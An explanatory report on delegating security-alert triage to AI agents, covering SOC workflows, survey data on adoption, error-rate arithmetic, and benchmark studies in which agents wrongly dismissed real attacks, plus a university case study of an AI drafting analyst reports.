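# AI in cyber operations: what security teams delegate to machines and what goes wrong

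## How security teams work and which decisions machines now take

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computers, networks and user accounts for signs of attack and responds to what it finds. Most of its work consists of small decisions under uncertainty, such as whether a warning matters, what caused it, and whether to disconnect a machine from the network while its owner is using it. Software has long made some of these decisions. Mail filters discard messages before anyone sees them, and antivirus programs delete files without human approval. Language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now also read a warning, search related records and write up a conclusion, which until recently was a human analyst's job.

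Security teams are small. The *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025), a yearly survey by the training company SANS Institute, gives ten full-time staff as the typical size of a security operations center (SOC) and reports that 79% of SOCs run day and night. With ten people working forty-hour weeks, a SOC that never closes has an average of two to three on duty at any hour, before accounting for leave.

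### One alert, from rule to repair

Suppose a word processor on an accountant's laptop starts a scripting tool, which then connects to an internet address that nobody in the company has contacted before. This behaviour is seldom legitimate, and two kinds of software can detect it. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software runs on each computer, records which program started which, and can isolate the computer. Security information and event management (SIEM) software stores the organisation's logs and alerts in searchable form, and its rules can combine sources, such as the laptop's behaviour and an odd sign-in to the accountant's mailbox. Either one issues an alert when activity matches a suspicious pattern. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports that 86% of respondents start a response from endpoint alerts, 78% from SIEM alerts and 77% from reports by ordinary users.

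Analysts' workload depends heavily on who wrote the detection rules and how. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of network detection rules in SOCs, found that rules create significantly more unnecessary work when they look for an indirect sign of malicious behaviour, don't limit repeated alerts, or don't separate failed attacks from successful ones. Broad rules, written in the hope of catching more, have the same effect. Some of the excess alerts that AI tools are now meant to reduce therefore come from the SOC's own rules.

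A tier-1 analyst, usually a junior one, triages the alert by making the first decision: whether to dismiss it (close it with no further review) or escalate it (pass it on). The analyst looks up the internet address, checks whether the laptop has done this before, and perhaps asks the IT department whether it installed anything that morning. Many organisations outsource this step, and Crowley describes outside firms that cover the nights or do the first sorting and escalate to internal staff.

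If the analyst escalates, a tier-2 colleague investigates what happened and how far it went. The colleague checks whether other computers contacted the same address, which email carried the document, and whether anyone has used the accountant's password elsewhere. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes this division of labour, in which tier-3 staff do forensic work and hunt for attacks that no rule has flagged. AI agents are used mostly at these two tiers. An AI agent is a language model that chooses and runs tool calls, such as log searches, in several steps toward a goal.

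The next step is containment, which means stopping the attack from spreading. Someone isolates the laptop, disables the account or blocks the address. Teams usually write these steps down beforehand as a playbook, a fixed sequence that people follow or software runs. Software that runs playbooks is called SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response). *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2025) distinguishes a SOAR, which carries out automated responses, from a SIEM, which only collects and analyses data. A companion document (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2025) gives isolating the source of an event as its example of a playbook action, and says such actions complement human responders without replacing them.

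Last, someone fixes the cause. They remove the malicious file, reset the password and, for a lasting fix, block external documents from starting scripts. This step often belongs to the IT department, which has other priorities. If IT leaves the gap open, the same alert is likely to come back.

### Why teams automate

The usual argument for automating alert review is that there are too many alerts for people to handle. The SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), which the vendor TandemTrace sponsored, calculates that a mid-sized organisation with 4,500 alerts a day, at ten minutes each, faces 750 hours of work daily. That would take nearly 94 analysts working eight-hour shifts without a break.

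The number of alerts a security team receives varies enormously. A Ponemon Institute survey of 649 North American practitioners, conducted for the AI vendor Crogl, found an average of 4,330 a day, CIO Dive reported. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026), written for the vendor Prophet Security, gives a median of roughly 100 among 250 respondents. A few very large organisations can pull an average far above the median, and the two surveys reached different people. At ten minutes each, 100 alerts take about seventeen hours, which two analysts can cover in a day, while 4,330 would need ninety analysts. On these figures, alert volume overwhelms large organisations, while a typical team may have more trouble covering nights and handling alerts that take much longer than ten minutes.

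Estimates of how many alerts nobody investigates are no more reliable. The Crogl survey implies 63%. Prophet Security's respondents put it at 28%, according to Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026), and 60% of them recalled an ignored alert that later became a serious incident. The TandemTrace-sponsored paper puts the share at nearly half and adds that two-thirds of teams cannot keep pace. It credits both figures to the 2025 SANS SOC survey, but Crowley's published report of that survey contains neither. Companies that sell a remedy publicized all three estimates, which rest on what respondents remember or believe. Many teams probably leave a substantial share of alerts uninvestigated, but nobody has shown how large that share is.

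Speed is the other reason. The same SANS Institute paper cites the security company CrowdStrike's average of 48 minutes between an attacker's first foothold and the move to further machines. In the *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025), 40% of organisations reported scoping or containing a confirmed threat within minutes of detecting it, while 38% needed hours. In organisations that need hours, the attacker has often reached other machines before anyone contains the threat. In an interview for Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks*, the incident responder Matt Bromiley described a faster intrusion, which went from reconnaissance to spreading between machines within minutes. His team judged the attacker's scripts likely to be AI-generated but had no proof.

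### Rules, classifiers and agents

Automation in the SOC has come in three generations, and most large teams run a mixture of them.

With fixed rules and playbooks, a person sets the condition and the response in advance. For example, if an address is on the block list, the system isolates the laptop and opens a ticket. The same input always gives the same result, and an analyst can read the rule to see why it fired, but nothing happens in cases the writer did not foresee. Rules and playbooks are still the main form of automated response. Lemon found that 76% of organisations used predefined playbooks to get from detection to response, while 36% used machine learning.

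A trained classifier learns from old alerts that analysts have labelled, so nobody has to write down what a harmless alert looks like. The software converts each new alert into a list of numbers (which rule fired, at what hour, how often the same laptop has triggered it before) and computes a score from them. It then passes the alert on or suppresses it, depending on whether the score crosses a cut-off. But the classifier also learns any mistakes the analysts made in labelling, and it has little basis for scoring an attack that resembles none of the old alerts. It also uses only the evidence it receives and does not gather more.

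An agent chooses each step based on what it has found so far, whereas a playbook runs the same lookups whatever the first one turns up. *The Evolution of Agentic AI in Cybersecurity* (Vinay, 2025) describes a loop in which the model reasons about the information it has, picks a tool, runs it, reads the result and revises its plan. In the case of the accountant's laptop, an agent might find that someone registered the internet address only the day before, search the SIEM for other machines that contacted it, discover a second laptop, and then open the email that both owners received.

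Vinay, a security researcher at Microsoft, describes how that freedom can go wrong. A wrong guess early on leads to a badly aimed search, and the results can then reinforce the guess. Some developers split the work among several agents, one to triage, one to investigate and one to check the conclusion against the evidence. This catches some errors, but when one agent endorses another's mistake, the error spreads faster. Other developers restrict the agent to a fixed list of functions with a set format for each request, so it cannot switch off a firewall rule if the list has no function for doing so. The format guarantees that a request is well formed, but the request may still not make sense.

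### How much authority the machine has

A tool's sophistication doesn't determine how much authority it has. A simple fixed rule can isolate a laptop from the network with nobody watching, while a very capable agent may have permission only to write a note. It helps to distinguish four levels of authority.

At the lowest level, the machine recommends. A model reads the laptop alert and comments that it looks malicious and should be escalated, and the analyst decides what to do. When a machine acts with approval, it prepares a step, such as isolating the laptop, and the analyst clicks yes or no. Security staff call this having a human in the loop. When a machine acts under supervision, or with a human on the loop, it acts before the analyst responds. The EDR software isolates the laptop at once and notifies an analyst, who can reconnect it. A machine acts alone when nobody reviews the decision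 before or after, as when a classifier closes low-severity alerts and no one opens them again.

Wrongly closing an alert, the example for the highest level, is harder to notice than wrongly isolating a laptop, even though it may look like the mildest of the four actions because it disturbs nobody's work. An accountant whose laptop drops off the network for no reason will call within minutes, and the team will learn of its error. Nobody complains about a wrongly dismissed alert, so the team may not find out until the attacker's actions reveal the mistake weeks later. When judging a delegation, it therefore makes sense to consider how anyone would notice a mistake as well as how drastic the action looks.

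### Counting the mistakes

Triage can go wrong in two ways. A false positive is harmless activity treated as an attack, and a false negative is an attack treated as harmless. The invented counts below are for a filter that sorted 10,000 alerts, 20 of which came from real attacks.

| | Real attack | Harmless activity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 18 | 482 (false positives) | 500 |
| Dismissed | 2 (false negatives) | 9,498 | 9,500 |
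| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

The miss rate is the share of real attack alerts that the filter dismissed, here 2 out of 20, or 10%. Some authors instead report recall, the share caught, which here is 90%. Precision is the share of escalated alerts that were real, here 18 out of 500, or 3.6%. Accuracy is the share of all alerts that the filter classified correctly, here 9,516 out of 10,000, or 95%. Accuracy is close to worthless here because a filter that dismissed every alert would score 99.8% and miss every attack.

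Precision is low because attacks are rare, and in practice they can be much rarer than in the table. Yang, Chen and colleagues measured the alerts of one working SOC in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*. Ndichu and colleagues cite that measurement as showing that about 0.01% of alerts, or one in 10,000, were linked to a true attack. At that rate, a filter with the same error rates as the one above would escalate roughly 540 alerts for each real attack among them. Statisticians call the mistake of ignoring this rarity the base-rate fallacy. The rarity of attacks limits any triage tool, and the only remedies are to make far fewer errors on harmless alerts or to generate fewer of them.

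"False positive" also covers alarms where the tool correctly spotted a behaviour that had a legitimate explanation inside the organisation. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic interviewed 21 practitioners for *99% False Positives*, which attributes most false positives to these "benign triggers". For example, an administrator who tests the strength of staff passwords looks much like a thief doing the same. A better detector would not help much in such cases, because the person or machine doing triage has to know that the administrator was due to run the test that day.

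Analysts never investigate some alerts. Ndichu and colleagues count these separately, as an uninvestigated rate, and the distinction matters when a vendor compares its product with human analysts. A tool that examines every alert and misses 10% of attacks may still catch more attacks than careful analysts who get through only half the queue.

### How far adoption has gone

The most widely circulated figure comes from *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026), in which 78% of 536 security and IT practitioners reported active use of AI in their cybersecurity strategy, up from 50% a year earlier. Over the same year, the share reporting significant shortcomings when AI detects or responds to threats rose from 45% to 63%. They complained of false positives, trouble recognising new kinds of attack, and confident but wrong statements. About two-thirds said that an AI tool had misled their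 team at least once in twelve months, and 9% said this had happened more than twenty times. Complaints may have risen because more teams now use the tools for more things, not because the tools got worse.

The 78% leaves out organisations that had decided against AI, because every respondent's organisation was already introducing it or planning to. The survey was also sponsored by a vendor, Backslash, and Bromiley works at Prophet Security, which sells AI for SOCs. The complaints are perhaps more credible than the other findings, because neither company had much to gain from them.

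Other surveys point to a similar level of use, much of it informal. Of the 444 respondents to Crowley's 2026 SOC survey, which the vendor Horizon3.ai sponsored, 79% used AI or machine learning, but only 36% had made it a defined part of SOC operations. The other 43% used it informally, for example by pasting a log into a chatbot with no agreed way of checking the answer. In Prophet Security's own survey, Kohgadai found that 40% were running AI in the SOC and another 56% were evaluating or piloting it. In the Crogl survey, 62% had some form of AI. ITPro's *Despite the hype, cybersecurity teams are still taking a cautious approach* reported lower use in a survey by ISC2, a professional body, that probably dates from 2025. In that survey, 30% of practitioners used AI tools in their daily work and 42% were exploring or testing them.

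Around four in five security teams use AI somewhere, and somewhat more than a third have built it into the way the SOC runs. Only 7% of the AI users in Bromiley's survey, or about one in twenty of all respondents, described their deployment as fully autonomous, with very little oversight. Lemon's survey, which the vendor Rapid7 sponsored, covered automated response of every kind, including playbooks. In that survey, 66% of respondents had partial automation and 13% had full automation, down from 16% the year before.

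Willingness to let AI decide without human review varies by task. In Bromiley's survey, 49% were confident in unreviewed AI decisions on classifying threats, 37% on triage, 37% on incident response and 30% on confirming that a threat is real. The gap between triage and confirmation is odd, because dismissing an alert means judging that there is no real threat behind it. Anyone who lets AI triage alone therefore already trusts it with much of the work of confirming threats. Few teams measure how accurately AI makes that judgement. Only 25% of Bromiley's respondents tracked recall, while 45% tracked the time and money saved. A team that tracked only the savings would count the 9,500 alerts in the table above that nobody had to read, but miss the two attacks among them.

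## Letting an AI system close alerts

An AI agent with permission to dismiss alerts takes over ruling out the harmless ones. No person then looks at the alerts it dismisses, so the team depends on the agent not to dismiss a real attack.

### How an agent triages one alert

For the alert from the accountant's laptop, the agent starts with the alert record, which contains the name of the rule, the computer, the user, the time and usually the log line that triggered the rule. It then chooses a search. It might first request everything the scripting tool did in the ten minutes around the alert, then a count of how often this rule has fired on this laptop before. The SIEM returns matching records or an empty list, which the agent adds to the text it is working from. After each result, the agent either searches again or writes a verdict to dismiss or escalate the alert, with a short justification.

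The hard parts are choosing the searches and knowing when to stop. Every search needs exact parameters, such as a field, a value and a time window. If the agent only searches within five minutes of the alert and the attacker was active an hour earlier, the search returns nothing, just as it would if there had been no attack.

Wrongly dismissing an alert does far more harm than wrongly escalating one, because a missed attack continues unnoticed, while a needless escalation only takes up an analyst's time. As a made-up example, suppose reviewing an alert costs $10 and missing an attack costs $100,000. Dismissing an alert without review then saves money only if the chance of an attack is below 1 in 10,000. An agent that dismisses every alert it considers more likely harmless than not would accept up to a 50% chance of an attack, which is 5,000 times too high.

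### Five agents and 1,247 alerts

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents make the damaging mistake. Its benchmark, ALERT-BENCH, replays recorded logs from a test network into a working SIEM, whose rules raise alerts. The agent starts each investigation with one alert and no other evidence. It can retrieve other alerts by rule, computer and time, search for everything involving a given user or address, count alerts, and look for unusual spikes. The correct answers stay hidden until scoring.

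The recordings cover four days in which an attacker mapped the directories of a web server, probed its WordPress software for weaknesses, scanned for other services and gained higher access rights on a machine. The researchers sampled 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from the attack and 1,022 from harmless activity such as staff logging in to their mail.

They then compared five common ways of organising an agent. All five used the same language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and the same search tools.

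| Approach | How the agent works | Attack alerts dismissed, of 225 | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches and decides in one pass | 91 | 40.4% |
| ReAct | Chooses each of up to five searches in light of the previous result | 116 | 51.6% |
| Self-Consistency | Runs the ReAct procedure three times and takes a majority vote | 122 | 54.2% |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own decision | 115 | 51.1% |
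| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then writes and answers checking questions before revising | 158 | 70.2% |

The ReAct and Self-Refine counts are calculated from totals in the paper. The simplest agent missed the fewest attacks and used the fewest tokens (word fragments), about 5,000 per alert. Chain-of-Verification, which missed the most attacks, used more than 33,000.

The agents sent between 8.5% and 14.0% of all alerts to analysts. This was too few, because 18% of the alerts came from the attack and a perfect agent would have sent all of those. Self-Consistency sent the fewest alerts to analysts and dismissed over half of the attack alerts.

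The logs usually held enough evidence to recognise the attack. At least one of the five agents caught 199 of the 225 attack alerts, but all five caught only 32. For the 167 that some agents caught and others missed, the outcome depended on how the researchers had organised the agent. A team that escalated an alert whenever any of the five agents did would have missed 26 attack alerts (11.6%) and sent 27% of all alerts to people.

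### Why the agents dismissed real attacks

The researchers recorded every search and result in all 6,235 investigations and found that the agents were much more likely to dismiss attack alerts when their searches found nothing. The ReAct agent dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. For Direct-Prompt, the figures were 80.0% and 27.6%. An empty result shows only that a particular search matched nothing, but the agents treated it as a sign of safety. Of the 602 wrong dismissals across the five approaches, 211 followed investigations that retrieved no records.

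This habit is hard to spot because it usually gives the right answer. Investigations without records also produced 937 correct dismissals, so a supervisor who checked such cases would have found about four in five of them right. In a real SOC, where attacks are much rarer than in this sample, nearly all would be right.

Longer searching did not help either. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when every search found something, but only 11.9% after two empty results. Some of that gap may exist because attacks that leave few traces are harder to recognise. But on the 120 attack alerts where both Direct-Prompt and ReAct retrieved records, they escalated similar numbers, 85 and 79 respectively. ReAct did worse overall largely because it more often finished without any records.

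Agents built on other models also miss evidence that is in the logs. In *APTInvestBench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) first checked which of the attacker's actions the available logs could prove in a set of reconstructed intrusions, then had eleven language models investigate them. On average, the models' searches retrieved enough evidence to prove 44.3% of those actions. If an agent's search finds little or nothing, that is therefore weak evidence that nothing happened.

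An agent became less accurate when it reviewed its own decisions. Self-Refine changed 95 decisions at its review stage, correcting 16 and breaking 79 that had been right. Chain-of-Verification changed 157, correcting 25 and breaking 132. Most of the errors Self-Refine introduced were false positives, which rose from 8 to 65. Chain-of-Verification instead dismissed real attacks it had first identified, and the number it caught fell from 121 to 67. In 74 of its 95 changes, Self-Refine had retrieved no new records, so it was mostly reinterpreting text it had already read.

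The agents also investigated no more thoroughly before dismissing an alert than before escalating one. The number of searches they ran before each verdict differed by at most 25%, and four of the five found fewer records before dismissing. ReAct, for instance, averaged 0.92 successful searches before a dismissal and 1.24 before an escalation. Dismissals should rest on more evidence than escalations, because wrongly dismissing an alert can do more harm than wrongly escalating one.

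### A redesign that makes dismissal harder

Tsegai and colleagues then built a system around these findings. They called it AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis), and it splits triage among four components that share a running record of the evidence:

- The Strategist, a language model, decides what to search for and commits to a proposed verdict, citing the records that support it.
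- The Executor, ordinary software with no language model, runs the searches. It records an empty result separately from a search that failed.
- The Adversary, a separate call to the language model, sees the proposed verdict and the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning. It looks for contradictions, unsupported claims and missing evidence.
- The Judge, another separate call, decides the case or orders a further round of searching, up to three rounds in all.

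The Judge needs concrete evidence of malicious activity to escalate an alert. To dismiss one, it needs either a positive explanation of why the activity is harmless or an investigation complete enough to justify closing the case. A search that finds nothing does not count as an explanation.

In one case from the test, the same user logged in to mail successfully seven times within three minutes, from one internal address. The Strategist proposed escalating the alert with 95% confidence, arguing that the logins were too close together for a person to have typed them. The Adversary replied that the record contained no failed logins or outside addresses, and that a mail program reconnecting would produce the same pattern. The Judge correctly dismissed the alert.

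AIDA, tested on the same 1,247 alerts with the same GPT-4.1 model, dismissed 7 of the 225 attack alerts, a miss rate of 3.1%. It sent 230 alerts (18.4%) to analysts, and only 12 of them were false alarms. It averaged 4.8 searches before dismissing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one. Each alert took 12.7 seconds and cost about 11 cents, which would come to roughly $470 a day at the Crogl survey's average of 4,330 alerts a day.

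The Adversary and the Judge reduced unnecessary escalations but did not catch any attacks that the Strategist had missed. The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time dismissing a harmless alert that the Strategist had wanted to escalate. This cut the number of escalations from 261 to 230, but the Strategist's own proposals would have missed the same seven attack alerts. In a smaller experiment on 300 alerts, the Strategist working alone missed 4 of 54 attack alerts, as many as the full system did, and used less than a fifth of the tokens.

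The Strategist's written instructions probably explain a good part of its large advantage over the five earlier agents. In them, the researchers told the model that a missed attack is far worse than a needless escalation, that it should try other search terms when a search finds little, and that for scanning activity the alert's own text may be the only evidence. Nearly all the attack alerts in the test came from scanning, and the researchers had refined these instructions on 170 other alerts from the same four days. They report no run in which the five earlier agents received the same instructions, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the wording and how much from the structure. For a SOC that already runs a triage agent, changing the instructions is still the easiest thing to try.

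### How far the result carries

The sample was easier to triage than the miss rates suggest. Two detection rules, both for web requests that the server had answered with an error, produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Escalating every alert from those two rules would have missed five attack alerts, two fewer than AIDA, and raised no false alarms. Nobody could have known this in advance, and on a busier website broken links would trigger the same rules every day. But the test contains few difficult cases, where an attack and routine work trigger the same rule.

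An agent can also miss most of an intrusion's alerts without missing the intrusion. One campaign caused all 225 attack alerts, and even Chain-of-Verification escalated 67 of them, so the analysts would have learned of the intruder whichever agent they used. Misses matter more when an attack sets off only one or two alerts, as can happen in the later stages of an intrusion. AIDA's record on those stages is less reassuring, since it missed all three alerts for service scanning and one of the two for the attacker gaining higher access rights. Five alerts are too few to estimate a miss rate, but alerts about higher access rights are the ones a team would least want to miss.

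Tsegai and colleagues ran AIDA on a second recording from the same collection, with a more varied attack that included password cracking and data theft. Of the 337 alerts, 20 were attack alerts, and AIDA caught 19 of them. In the one it missed, the Strategist searched for a web path that occurred only once, so the search returned only the original alert. The Adversary and the Judge, which saw the same incomplete evidence, agreed with the dismissal. Separate reviewers can correct a misreading, but they will miss a record that was never retrieved unless they suspect a gap and ask for it. In the main test with GPT-4.1, the Judge never ordered another round.

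AIDA's miss rate on the 300-alert sample depended heavily on the model it used. It missed 7% of attack alerts with Qwen3.5 9B, a small open-weight model, 39% with the much larger GPT-OSS 120B, and 91% with Llama 3.1 8B. With Gemma4 31B it missed none, but more than a third of its escalations were false alarms. A SOC that adopts the design with a different model therefore can't assume it will get the published miss rate. The recordings also date from 2022 or earlier, so they contain no attacker who plants text in the logs to mislead a language model.

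### Tests with other models and other logs

A constrained workflow had a large effect in a smaller study from the University of Oslo and the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026) let a model choose from a short list of prepared database queries, add one query of its own, and run a keyword search. Ordinary software checked the requests and enforced limits on them. A second call to the model summarised the results, and a third returned "malicious", "benign" or "uncertain", or sent the case back for another round of queries. The invented alert contained only the words "Suspicious behaviour". Four inexpensive models each investigated it 100 times with half an hour of logs from an attack, and 100 times with half an hour of harmless logs.

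With the workflow, the models called the attack malicious in 81% to 100% of runs. Without it they never did. Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5-mini answered "uncertain" almost every time, Qwen3 did so in about two-thirds of runs, and Gemma 3 always answered "benign". (The text of the paper has all four calling the attack benign, but its own table shows otherwise.)

The models without the workflow saw only a statistical summary of the logs, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the workflow's structure from that of the extra evidence it provided. Running a model a hundred times on the same half hour of logs measures its consistency, but gives little evidence of how it would handle other attacks. This attack was easy to find, with 286 failed logins for a single user, and the instructions suggested "failure" as a search word. On the harmless logs, Claude 3 Haiku and Qwen3 correctly answered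 "benign" in 89% and 85% of runs, while GPT-5-mini answered "uncertain" in all 100. Always answering "uncertain" is safe, but an agent that never closes an alert saves no triage work. The "uncertain" verdict is still worth copying because it lets a system hand over a case without calling it an attack.

Models can err just as badly in the other direction, by flagging harmless activity as malicious. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave five models from 2025 the relevant logs in blocks of a few hundred lines, so the models did not have to search for them. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick each recognised all ten attacks. But Gemini 2.5 Pro also flagged 134 of 166 harmless blocks as malicious, so its perfect detection rate is weak evidence that it can tell attacks from harmless activity. GPT-5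 flagged 15. Ten attacks is also a very small sample, since a model that misses one attack in four on average would still catch all ten about 6% of the time.

Together with the ALERT-BENCH results, these results suggest that models are worse at finding evidence than at interpreting it. Models given the evidence tended to overestimate the threat, while a model that had to search for evidence dismissed alerts too readily. The two tests used different models and instructions, so this interpretation is plausible but not established.

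Data from working SOCs would be stronger evidence, but the one published test of this kind doesn't report recall separately, the share of alerts needing action that the system caught. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) used several thousand investigations from production environments, and several of its authors work for the vendor Fluency Security. Splitting the work among specialised agents raised the F1 score for alerts that needed action from 0.66 to 0.78, but it also raised the median time per alert from 45 to 152 seconds. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so with a score of 0.78 the system could have missed anywhere from none to 36% of the alerts that needed action, depending on how many false alarms it raised. A buyer can't decide from that whether to let such a system close alerts.

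The ALERT-BENCH figures come from GPT-4.1, which dates from April 2025, and newer models very likely miss less. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on 25 incident investigations and 135 triage cases. Recent models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 significantly outperformed their predecessors. Each triage case came with the network recording that held the evidence, so this test also leaves out much of the searching.

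The newest models with published triage scores appear to be Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. All four scored 10 out of 10 in tests by Elastic, a company that sells a SIEM. Elastic says its graders check which tools a model called, and a model that declares a file malicious or clean without running the lookup can score at most 6. But the triage questions all concern one simulated intrusion, so a model that called every alert an attack would reach the right verdict each time. A perfect score is therefore weak evidence that a model can tell attacks from harmless activity. The same four models scored between 6.2 and 6.8 on investigation.

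Models do worse when they have to find an attack in the logs without an alert to start from, a task known as hunting. MSSP Alert reported a hunting test by Simbian, a vendor that sells AI for security teams, in which models searched real attack records covering 105 attack procedures. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an average of 46%, and every model, including Claude Opus 4.7, missed entire categories of attack.

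No triage miss rate seems to be public for models from the second half of 2026. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) tests Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 on writing detection rules, not triage. The ALERT-BENCH miss rates probably overstate what a current model would miss, but nobody has publicly measured by how much.

### Why nearly perfect closures can hide the misses

When attacks are rare, the share of an agent's dismissals that were correct is almost as poor a measure of its safety as overall accuracy, though it is a natural figure for a team to check. Suppose 10 of 10,000 alerts come from attacks, and an agent misses 40% of those 10 but raises no false alarms. It dismisses 4 attack alerts and 9,990 harmless ones, so about 99.96% of its dismissals are correct. The table, which also assumes no false alarms, shows how little this figure changes with the miss rate.

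| Miss rate | Attack alerts dismissed, of 10 | Share of dismissals that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 99.90% |
| 40% | 4 | 99.96% |
| 10% | 1 | 99.99% |
| 0% | 0 | 100% |

The share of dismissals that are wrong is roughly the share of alerts that are attacks multiplied by the agent's miss rate, or 0.001 × 0.4 = 0.0004 in this case. Because attacks are so rare, this share stays small even when the agent misses many of them. With one attack in 10,000 alerts, the rate that Yang, Chen and colleagues measured in a working SOC, the same agent would be right in 99.996% of its dismissals.

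The rarity of real attacks also changes the mix of alerts that analysts receive. AIDA raised false alarms on 12 of 1,022 harmless alerts, or about 1.2%. If that rate held for the 10,000 alerts above, analysts would get about 117 false alarms along with the 10 real attack alerts. About one escalation in 13 would be real, compared with 95% in the benchmark. Analysts would still read far fewer than 10,000 alerts, but their job would be very different from the one the benchmark figures suggest.

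A high rate of agreement with human analysts can hide missed attacks. Help Net Security's *Analysts got 19 minutes back every hour* (2026) describes 124 days of customer trials in which software from the vendor Stellar Cyber evaluated 138,475 alerts and closed 8,047 of them on its own as false positives. Its verdicts matched human analysts' 99.7% of the time, but the article gives no miss rate. If the remaining 0.3% applied evenly, about 24 of the closures were wrong. If one alert in 10,000 came from a real attack, the whole set contained only about 14 such alerts. The software could therefore have closed all of them and still reached 99.7% agreement. Nothing suggests that it did, and the company keeps a human review step in the workflow.

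Finding wrongly dismissed attacks through spot checks takes a lot of work. If 4 of 9,994 dismissed alerts are attacks, an analyst who rereads a random 500 has about a one-in-five chance of finding at least one. To estimate the agent's miss rate, a team needs to give it many alerts already known to be attacks, such as alerts from attacks the team staged, and count how many it closes.

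## Letting an AI system investigate while an analyst signs the report

A more cautious arrangement leaves the decision on every alert to a person. An AI agent runs the searches and drafts a report, and an analyst reads the draft, changes it where necessary and files it under their own name. This saves less work than letting the agent close alerts, because someone still has to read every case. It saves time only if checking a draft is faster than investigating from scratch, and it protects the organisation only if the analyst notices when the draft is wrong.

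### A companion in a university SOC

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement in detail, based on fourteen months of fieldwork in the SOC of a large university. Two doctoral students worked regular shifts there as tier-1 analysts and built an AI agent, the SOC AI Companion, around that job. Most of their colleagues were also students, who worked 10 to 20 hours a week.

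To close a ticket (the record of one alert), an analyst typically looked up an outside internet address in a reputation service, then searched the SIEM for the internal address that had contacted it. A third system linked that internal address to a device, and a fourth linked the device to its owner. Each lookup needed the result of the one before, so analysts spent much of a shift copying values between browser tabs and only a small part of it judging whether alerts were real intrusions.

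The Companion does these lookups and drafts the report. Its tools are read-only, so it can retrieve tickets and search logs but can't close a ticket or disable an account. If an investigation goes wrong, it wastes time but changes nothing in the university's systems. The language model runs on a computer inside the SOC, so names and internal addresses never leave the network. For most of the study, the model was GLM-4.7-Flash, which is small enough to share one machine with the rest of the system.

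Analysts could rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions for what order to run searches in, when to abandon a line of inquiry and how to lay out the report. Several analysts kept their own versions and switched between them.

In the last four months, the researchers opened the Companion to other analysts, who could choose whether to use it. The SOC's managers admitted only experienced staff, all with at least six months in the job, because beginners would be more likely to miss errors in the drafts.

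### What analysts kept and what they cut

Six analysts used the Companion on 108 tickets between late April and the end of July 2026. The researchers compared each draft with the report the analyst filed.

| Part of the draft | Tickets where the analyst kept it, of 108 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Text, in whole or in part | 98 | 91% |
| Verdict | 72 | 67% |
| Recommended action | 74 | 69% |

Analysts usually either kept the Companion's draft almost whole or wrote most of the report themselves. In 20 tickets, they pasted in nearly the entire draft and changed only the recommendation, so they evidently valued the Companion's evidence more than its judgement.

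When analysts changed a verdict, they nearly always made it less serious. The table compares the Companion's verdicts with the final ones. Some of its cells were calculated by subtraction from totals in the paper.

| Companion's verdict | Closed as benign | Closed as uncertain | Closed as malicious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 0 | 0 | 38 |
| Uncertain | 26 | 12 | 2 | 40 |
| Malicious | 7 | 1 | 22 | 30 |

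Analysts lowered 34 verdicts and raised two. They deleted the recommended action in 34 tickets and never added a stronger one. They accepted all 38 benign verdicts. A reviewer who accepts every benign verdict would not catch wrong dismissals like those Tsegai and colleagues found.

All 38 tickets may well have been harmless, since most alerts are, but the study can't confirm this because nobody investigated them independently. The analysts had read the Companion's reasoning before they decided, and they chose which tickets to give it, perhaps avoiding unusual ones. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that the Companion was accurate. Banstola and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest hiring outside analysts to redo some of the tickets.

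In 26 tickets, the analyst deleted the Companion's statement that it was uncertain and closed the case as benign. That is reasonable if the analyst knows something the logs don't contain. But unless the analyst also wrote down what settled the question, a colleague who opens the ticket months later will find a firm verdict and no sign that the evidence was inconclusive.

### Cloudflare tunnels and local knowledge

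Fifteen of the 26 tickets that analysts changed from uncertain to benign came from a single detection rule, which flags connections to the default addresses of Cloudflare tunnels. These tunnels make a program on a private computer reachable from the internet. A student might use one to show a web project to a friend, while an attacker might use one to control an infected laptop. The logs can look the same in both cases, so the Companion marked the tickets as uncertain.

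The analysts knew that students on this network ran their own devices and that tunnels were common there. None of the Companion's tools could look up how often such an alert turns out to be harmless at this university. Alahmadi and colleagues call these harmless alerts "benign triggers".

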